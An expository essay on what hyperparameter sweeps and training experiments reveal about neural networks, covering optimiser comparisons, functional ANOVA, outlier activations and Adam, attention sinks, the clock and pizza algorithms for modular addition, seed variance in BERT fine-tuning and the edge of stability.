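A 2% error in loss is enough to account for the whole disputed speed-up of about 40%. The loss of a language model falls very slowly with computation C, roughly as C^(−0.05), so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% more computation.

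I don't think the dispute is settled. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and they checked this with a full sweep only for AdamW, so Muon's settings could have been slightly off. But they also trained some models on up to sixteen times as much data per parameter as Qiu and colleagues did, and used larger batches. The finding that Muon's advantage disappears in large models could reflect Muon itself or how people set its learning rate.

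### Second place for an unused idea

AlgoPerf is a benchmark that measures how quickly an optimiser trains networks on nine tasks, from translation to reconstructing medical scans. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest results, for which each of 13 entries had to use the same hyperparameters, except the batch size, for all nine tasks.

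A version of AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, came second. It phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average was hardly ever active and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth. Someone who saw only the ranking would have had good reason to think the slow average worked.

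Even with careful tuning, "which optimiser is better?" has no answer until someone says how much tuning is allowed. In sweeps of 100 configurations per optimiser, Muon had a speed score of 1.97 and NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, had 1.51 when each could use its best settings for every task. With a single configuration for all tasks, NAdamW led by 0.99 to 0.93. (Some of the training times behind these scores are extrapolated.)

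### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Nate Soares has argued that modern AI engineering consists of building huge networks and training them on huge amounts of data, and has little to do with understanding minds. One reply compares the engineers to the Wright brothers, who learned how wings work by testing many of them.

In 1901 the Wright brothers began to doubt the published figures they had used to design their gliders. They built a wind tunnel and a balance to measure the forces on wings, and tested more than two hundred wing shapes. Their next glider had about the same wing area as the last, but its wings were longer and narrower, and it flew much better. On this view, a science starts with systematic trial and error, so the brothers were doing more than tinkering.

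I think this is right about the Wrights, but their tests differed from a typical sweep. They measured the lift and drag of small model wings, not how far a glider flew. They could then put the results into a formula:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

where C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and k is the same for every wing. The tunnel gave them tables of C. From their own glides they also worked out that k was about 0.0033 instead of the accepted 0.005, which had made predicted lift about half as large again as it should have been. With the corrected formula they could calculate the lift of a wing that nobody had built. If they had only recorded which of two hundred gliders flew furthest, they would have had a good glider and not much else.

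Some work on tuning does resemble the wind tunnel. The 1/d rule lets an engineer choose a learning rate for a network that hasn't been trained yet, and gives a reason for the choice. Wen and colleagues fitted formulas to the best settings of small models and used them to predict settings for larger ones. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the full sweep's. Both results reach the second grade of understanding, predicting untested perturbations, but only for the loss and not for what the network learns to do.

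### Functional ANOVA

Researchers can also use an ordinary sweep to work out which settings caused the differences in score. One method is functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which Frank Hutter and colleagues applied to hyperparameters in 2014. It splits the variation in the scores into a part for each setting alone and a part for each combination of settings.

Take two settings with two values each, and these invented accuracies:

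| | Short warm-up | Long warm-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| High learning rate | 60 | 84 | 72 |
| Average | 65 | 79 | 72 |

- **Warm-up.** The column averages lie 7 below and 7 above the overall average of 72, which gives a variance of 7² = 49.
- **Learning rate.** Both row averages are 72, so the variance is 0.
- **Interaction.** For the low rate and short warm-up, the averages alone predict 72 + 0 − 7 = 65, but the score is 70. The difference is 5 in size in all four cells, which gives 5² = 25.

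The total is 74, so warm-up accounts for 66% of the variance, the learning rate for 0% and their interaction for 34%. The learning rate still matters despite its 0%, because raising it lowers performance by 10 points with a short warm-up and improves it by 10 with a long one.

The percentages also depend on the values tried. If the sweep had included only long warm-ups, the learning rate would account for all of the variance. With more settings, there are too many combinations to train, so Hutter and colleagues fitted decision trees to the available results and analysed the trees' predictions.

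Kasimbeg and colleagues rank hyperparameters differently, by how much the values in the best 10% of runs differ from all the values tried. The learning rate was consistently among the top two. But their index also depends on the range of values tried. If we try values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the best runs all use 0.5, the index is 0.25. If the best runs all use 0, the index is 0.5, although the setting needs to be just as precise in both cases.

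Their results for Muon give a real example, in which the two factors are the choice between two sets of hyperparameters and whether the graphics processors share Muon's extra calculations or each do all of them. The four benchmark scores are 0.297, 0.314, 0.383 and 0.423. By my calculation, the hyperparameters account for 91% of the variance, sharing the work for 8% and the interaction for 1%. This is useful for anyone who wants to improve Muon's score, but it doesn't explain why those hyperparameters suit Muon or how the trained networks translate a sentence or recognise a picture.

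### Turning a sweep into an experiment

The *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), a guide by Varun Godbole, George Dahl and colleagues, recommends spending most tuning effort on learning about the problem rather than on getting the best score. Each round of runs should address a specific question, which determines whether each hyperparameter is scientific, nuisance or fixed. Scientific hyperparameters are the ones the question is about. Nuisance hyperparameters have to be retuned for each value of the scientific ones to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay the same throughout, so the conclusion may hold only for those values.

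Suppose we ask whether a network with eight layers is more accurate than one with four. The number of layers is scientific and the learning rate is a nuisance. The accuracies are invented:

| Learning rate | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80 | 83 |
| 0.004 | 82 | 76 |

If we had kept the learning rate at 0.004, we would have concluded that extra layers lower the score by 6 points. With the best rate for each network, the deeper one scores 83 and the shallower one 82. *ARO* (2026), which compares optimisers for the hidden layers of language models, similarly tunes the learning rate for the established methods as well as the new one. It also matches the optimisers used for the remaining layers, so that any difference in loss should come only from the method under test.

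A lead of 1 point could still be luck. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, we need about eight new runs of each winning configuration before the lead is twice its standard error. It also matters that we chose the question before looking at the results. Someone who looks through 20 independent comparisons for anything interesting, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real.

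This would only establish which network scores better. To learn what the networks do, we also have to measure some behaviour other than the loss. For example, training accuracy alone couldn't distinguish those of Wang and Murfet's bracket models that checked the nesting from those that only counted, but a test on the sequences left out of training could. Researchers have explained a few behaviours with sweeps that included such measurements.

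However, retuning can make it unclear why networks behave differently. Suppose the eight-layer networks check the nesting and the four-layer ones only count. If we gave each depth its own best learning rate, either the depth or the learning rate could be the reason. To study behaviour, we should therefore test the networks from all four cells of the table, not just those with the best learning rate for each depth.

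## Training experiments that explain a behaviour

The best-studied training experiments of this kind concern a few coordinates of the residual stream that hold far larger numbers than the rest.

### Large activations in particular coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain positions in the residual stream's list of numbers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In theory, no position should be special, because every layer multiplies the list by a matrix when it reads from it and again when it writes to it. We could rotate the list, so that each new number is a mixture of the old ones, and undo the rotation in the matrices without changing the function the network computes.

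Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted any activation larger than 6 in size as an outlier. A typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. Their more general measure was kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / [average of (x − μ)²]²

where the x are the activations for one token and μ is their mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the last one is 30, the kurtosis is about 220. Some studies subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis.

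They tested three possible causes:

- **Normalisation.** LayerNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. With a single factor for all coordinates, the outliers were as strong as before or stronger.
- **Rounding when the model runs.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour some coordinates. But rotating a trained model changed its loss by less than a new seed would.
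- **Rounding during training.** They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of its residual stream was almost exactly 3. The outliers were still there in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations. When every layer had its own rotation, they almost disappeared there too.

The outliers therefore seem to develop when many layers train in the same coordinates. The most likely remaining cause was the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's update by that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (5, 0). Adam's first step is about (α, 0), where α is the learning rate. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3, 4), Adam's step is about (α, α), which is 41% longer and isn't parallel to the gradient. Plain gradient descent takes the same step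 whichever axes we use. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only tentatively, because they hadn't trained a model with another optimiser.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran that experiment on a 12-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis rose above 100. With gradient descent plus momentum, it stayed near 0, although the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The extra steps are unlikely to explain the low kurtosis, since with Adam the outliers grew as training went on.

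Adam isn't the only cause, although Elhage and colleagues call this conclusive. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, built OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's scaling in randomly rotated coordinates. In a 130-million-parameter model, it lowered the kurtosis from 140 to 3 with single-factor normalisation, but only from 245 to 188 with ordinary LayerNorm. Either LayerNorm or Adam therefore seemed to be enough to keep the kurtosis high, like the two redundant parts in y = max(a, b). Elhage and colleagues had changed only the normalisation, so their experiment couldn't rule out LayerNorm as a second cause.

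He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also suspect an interaction between normalisation and Adam-like optimisers, but they got a much larger effect by changing only the optimiser. In a model with LayerNorm, kurtosis (defined slightly differently, with a minimum of 1) was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP, which applies AdamW in rotated coordinates chosen using the gradients. OrthoAdam's weak effect alongside LayerNorm may therefore be specific to its random rotations.

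Lowering Adam's learning rate also reduced the outliers, as did raising its ε setting, which makes Adam behave more like momentum. Raising ε from 0.00000001 to 0.00001 lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6. This is useful evidence because a larger ε makes Adam treat coordinates more alike without replacing the optimiser.

Nobody has fully explained how this scaling produces the outliers. He and colleagues derive an identity that holds throughout training. With each term suitably scaled,

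kurtosis + correlations between coordinates = similarity between inputs

where the last term is larger if different inputs produce similar activations. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the highest kurtosis, over 1,000, was also the one where inputs looked most alike. The identity allows greater similarity to appear as correlations instead of outliers. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam pushes it into the kurtosis, while SOAP's rotations spread it among the correlations.

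### Attention sinks

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token of a text, even when that token means nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu and colleagues varied the optimisation, data, loss function and architecture of language models. Attention sinks appeared once a model had trained effectively on enough data, and their position depended on the data and the loss function. The researchers had to change how heads distribute their attention to remove the sinks.

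An ordinary head uses the softmax function, which turns a score xᵢ for each token into a share of attention:

shareᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / [exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …]

Softmax makes a head's attention shares add up to 1. If a head that detects dates gives both tokens of a two-token text a score of −5, each token still receives half of the head's attention. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force the shares to add up to 1, no attention sinks appeared in models with up to 1 billion parameters.

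Kaul and colleagues made a smaller change. They added 1 to the denominator of softmax and called the result softmax-1. In the two-token example, each share falls from 0.5 to about 0.0067, so the head can give the text almost no attention. They trained two models, one with each function and otherwise identical. The first token received the most attention in 53% of cases with softmax and in 2% with softmax-1.

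This explains why heads need a sink, but not why the sink is the first token. A language model normally lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one every token can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues removed this restriction for the first ten tokens, the sink moved to the fifth token.

Another experiment tested whether position information was responsible for the attention sink. A model trained without position information still had a sink, but it was weaker, with the first token receiving the most attention in 20% of cases instead of 33%.

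Other researchers had suggested that sinks cause the large activations. The table gives Kaul and colleagues' results for a 130-million-parameter model trained with each combination of attention function and optimiser.

| Attention | Optimiser | First token gets most attention | Kurtosis at first token | Kurtosis at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Adam | 53% | 515 | 142 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 2% | 175 | 144 |
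| Softmax | OrthoAdam | 42% | 446 | 20 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 2% | 10 | 7 |

Softmax-1 removes the sink but has almost no effect on the kurtosis at later tokens. OrthoAdam does roughly the reverse. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are unrelated. This fits the results at later tokens but not at the first token, where the kurtosis becomes small only if both settings change, an effect that changing only one setting would not have shown.

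The account of sinks predicts which changes to the attention function should remove them, so it reaches the second grade of understanding, predicting the effects of untested perturbations. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues for a stronger claim, that softmax models need sinks for certain tasks. Neither result explains what a head responds to when it attends to something other than a sink.

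### The clock and the pizza

A training setting can also determine which algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found that such a network adds the numbers as angles around a circle, like hours on a clock. Zhong and colleagues asked whether other networks trained on the same task learn the same method.

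Both methods start by placing the numbers on a circle. Number a gets the angle wa, with w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k, and so becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa). The network usually has several such circles, with different values of k.

The **clock** algorithm adds the two angles, using identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

This requires multiplying a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other, which attention can do.

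The **pizza** algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. The same kind of identity gives

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The part in the last brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 and 8 + 5 both come to 1, and their midpoints lie on the same line but on opposite sides of the centre. The network has to identify which line the midpoint is on, regardless of the side. It can do this with an absolute value, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

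Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm can't work out the sum of two numbers that are opposite each other on a circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross, and so do 2 and 8, which have a different sum. A network can compensate by combining several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

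The two algorithms give different formulas for the logit of a possible answer c:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, the second cosine is 1, so the clock's logit is the same for every pair, but the pizza's depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measure this with "distance irrelevance", the average spread of correct logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread over all pairs. A low value suggests the pizza. They also compare the gradients for the two inputs, which should match in a pizza network because it uses only the average of the inputs.

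| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Match between gradients | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

In the network with constant attention, they then kept one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, this network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza algorithm predicts.

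To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, the researchers trained networks with intermediate attention strengths and with different widths. The learned algorithm changed abruptly as these settings varied. Attention supplies the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs, and without attention the network has to use a method that works with absolute values. This explanation comes close to the third grade of understanding, which is stating the mechanism, and it links the mechanism to the setting that produced it.

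*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) questions how different the algorithms are, describing both as approximate versions of a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, in a pizza network's group of neurons with *k* = 15, a neuron that responds strongly to an input *a* also responds strongly to *a* ± 4, because 59/15 is about 4. Each group narrows down the answer, and the groups together identify it. Once the inputs are relabelled, the pizza neurons look the same as simpler ones.

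Both descriptions can be right, because they belong to different levels in Marr's sense. The shared description explains why either network can do the task. To predict which sums will fail after we remove all but one circle, we still need to know whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the initial weights could also change the algorithm a network learns. Training experiments therefore need several seeds per setting, because a new seed can change the algorithm as well as the score.

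McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give the best-known demonstration that the random seed alone can change how a model generalises. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test questions ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

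The models with low accuracy on such sentences seem to rely mainly on shared words, while the better ones use word order. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the two kinds of model lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space. The seed had therefore led to different kinds of solution.

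Suppose a network learns a shortcut with half of all random seeds, whatever the learning rate. If we train one model at each of two learning rates, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the first learns the shortcut and the second doesn't. We might then wrongly attribute the shortcut to the learning rate. With five models at each rate, the chance that all five at the first rate learn it and none at the second do is 1 in 1,024. An explanation based on one run per setting is much weaker than it looks, even if the researcher has reverse-engineered both networks perfectly.

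But some differences between seeds are only noise from the limited number of test questions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small language task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. They estimate that with unlimited test questions it would have been 0.21 and 2.08. Real differences between trained copies of the same model therefore account for about 7% of the variance for the smaller model and 86% for the larger. The 66-point range in McCoy and colleagues' experiment is far too wide to be test noise.

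Several groups have found in different models that replacing Adam reduces the large activations, so this result has stronger support than a single pair of runs would give.

### The edge of stability

Other sweeps have helped to explain training itself. Gradient descent with learning rate η has a simple stability limit, which we can derive for one weight w with the loss

L(w) = ½sw²

Here s is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves. The gradient is sw, so each step changes w to

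w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

After t steps, w is (1 − ηs)ᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks towards the minimum only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, which for positive s means

s < 2/η

With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on sharpness is 20. At 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w alternates in sign while shrinking towards zero. At 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and after 50 steps it is 117 times as large as at the start.

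Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent, using the whole training set for each step, at different learning rates η. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached about 2/η and then stayed near that value. The loss no longer fell at every step, but it kept falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

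A quadratic loss can't explain this, because w would grow without limit once s passed 2/η. In a network, though, the sharpness changes as the weights move. When the weights swing a distance x to either side along the sharpest direction, this adds about ½x²∇S to the average gradient, where ∇S points in the direction that increases the sharpness S fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the swings push the weights towards lower sharpness. The swings then die down, the sharpness rises again, and the process repeats.

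Cohen and another group of colleagues turned this into a theory of central flows in 2024. They replaced the jagged path of the weights with a smooth average path. With one unstable direction, it follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings and t counts steps. At the edge of stability, S stays constant, which determines σ². The rate of change of S is ∇S · dw/dt, and setting this to zero gives

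σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

The theory therefore predicts both the average path and the size of the swings around it. The paper also derives central flows for adaptive optimisers such as RMSProp, a relative of Adam.

The theory explains how the weights move during training, including at learning rates nobody has tried, but it doesn't explain what the network computes. The relation between sharpness and learning rate is the same whether a network is learning to recognise dogs or to add numbers. If we knew only that an addition network had reached a sharpness of 20, we couldn't tell whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

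### Whether optimisers find different solutions

A neural network's loss has many minima, so two optimisers can end up at different ones. If the loss had a single minimum, the choice between good optimisers would affect only how fast training reached it. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should study how the resulting solutions differ, and choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed.

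We can use Muon to test the account of outliers given above, because it doesn't scale each weight separately. The gradient for a weight matrix can be written as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of G along each of them. Muon approximates the update UVᵀ, which gives all these directions equal strength. If we rotate the coordinates by a matrix R, the gradient becomes RG and Muon's update becomes RUVᵀ, so the update rotates with the gradient. If the account is right, Muon should produce fewer outliers than Adam.

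Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested this on models with 1.4 billion parameters. They also rounded the weights and activations to 4 bits, which saves memory but works badly if one activation is much larger than the rest. The architecture changes in the last row are single-factor normalisation and an extra matrix next to each of the embedding layers, which convert between tokens and activations.

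| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | about 100,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 934 |
| Muon throughout | 361 | 11.7 | about 1,000,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and both architecture changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.4 |

Switching most of the model to Muon lowered the kurtosis by only 13%. Nearly all of the improvement in the last row appeared after the architecture changes, and no model in the comparison combined Adam with both of those changes. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) rightly warns that we have to separate the optimiser's contribution from that of the architecture changes. The model in the last row still had attention sinks, which is further evidence that sinks don't require large activations.

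The outlier explanation doesn't predict another result in the table. Using Muon throughout gave a much lower kurtosis than Adam but an even worse perplexity after rounding. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch when comparing six optimisers. It measured outliers by dividing the largest activation by the median one. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo, another optimiser that doesn't treat each weight separately, had the highest. Yet among models that had reached the same loss, those trained with Shampoo were harmed least by rounding at most sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy after rounding was 63.9% with Shampoo, 62.5% with AdamW and 47.8% with Muon.

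They explain this by following the rounding error through the network. Each layer adds some error and passes on error from earlier layers. If a model starts with an error of 1% and each of the next 20 layers enlarges it by a fifth, it ends with an error of 38%. Another model might start with 3% and pass it on unchanged. The first model would score better on a measure of outliers in one layer, although the second ends with less rounding error.

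*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports a result more favourable to Muon: models trained with it lost less accuracy after rounding than those trained with Adam on six of eight benchmarks. But the study used a more careful rounding method than Vlassis and colleagues, and Muon lowered the activation kurtosis on only four of the benchmarks. Whether Muon makes a model easier to round therefore seems to depend on the architecture and the rounding method.

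Even a reliable difference in outliers wouldn't show that two optimisers lead networks to learn different algorithms, because rotating a suitable network can remove its outliers without changing the function it computes. A better test of Pascanu and colleagues' claim would be to train networks on modular addition with Adam and Muon, using many seeds for each, and compare those that reach the same loss. If networks trained with one optimiser learned the clock algorithm far more often, the choice of optimiser would have affected the algorithm as well as the coordinates.
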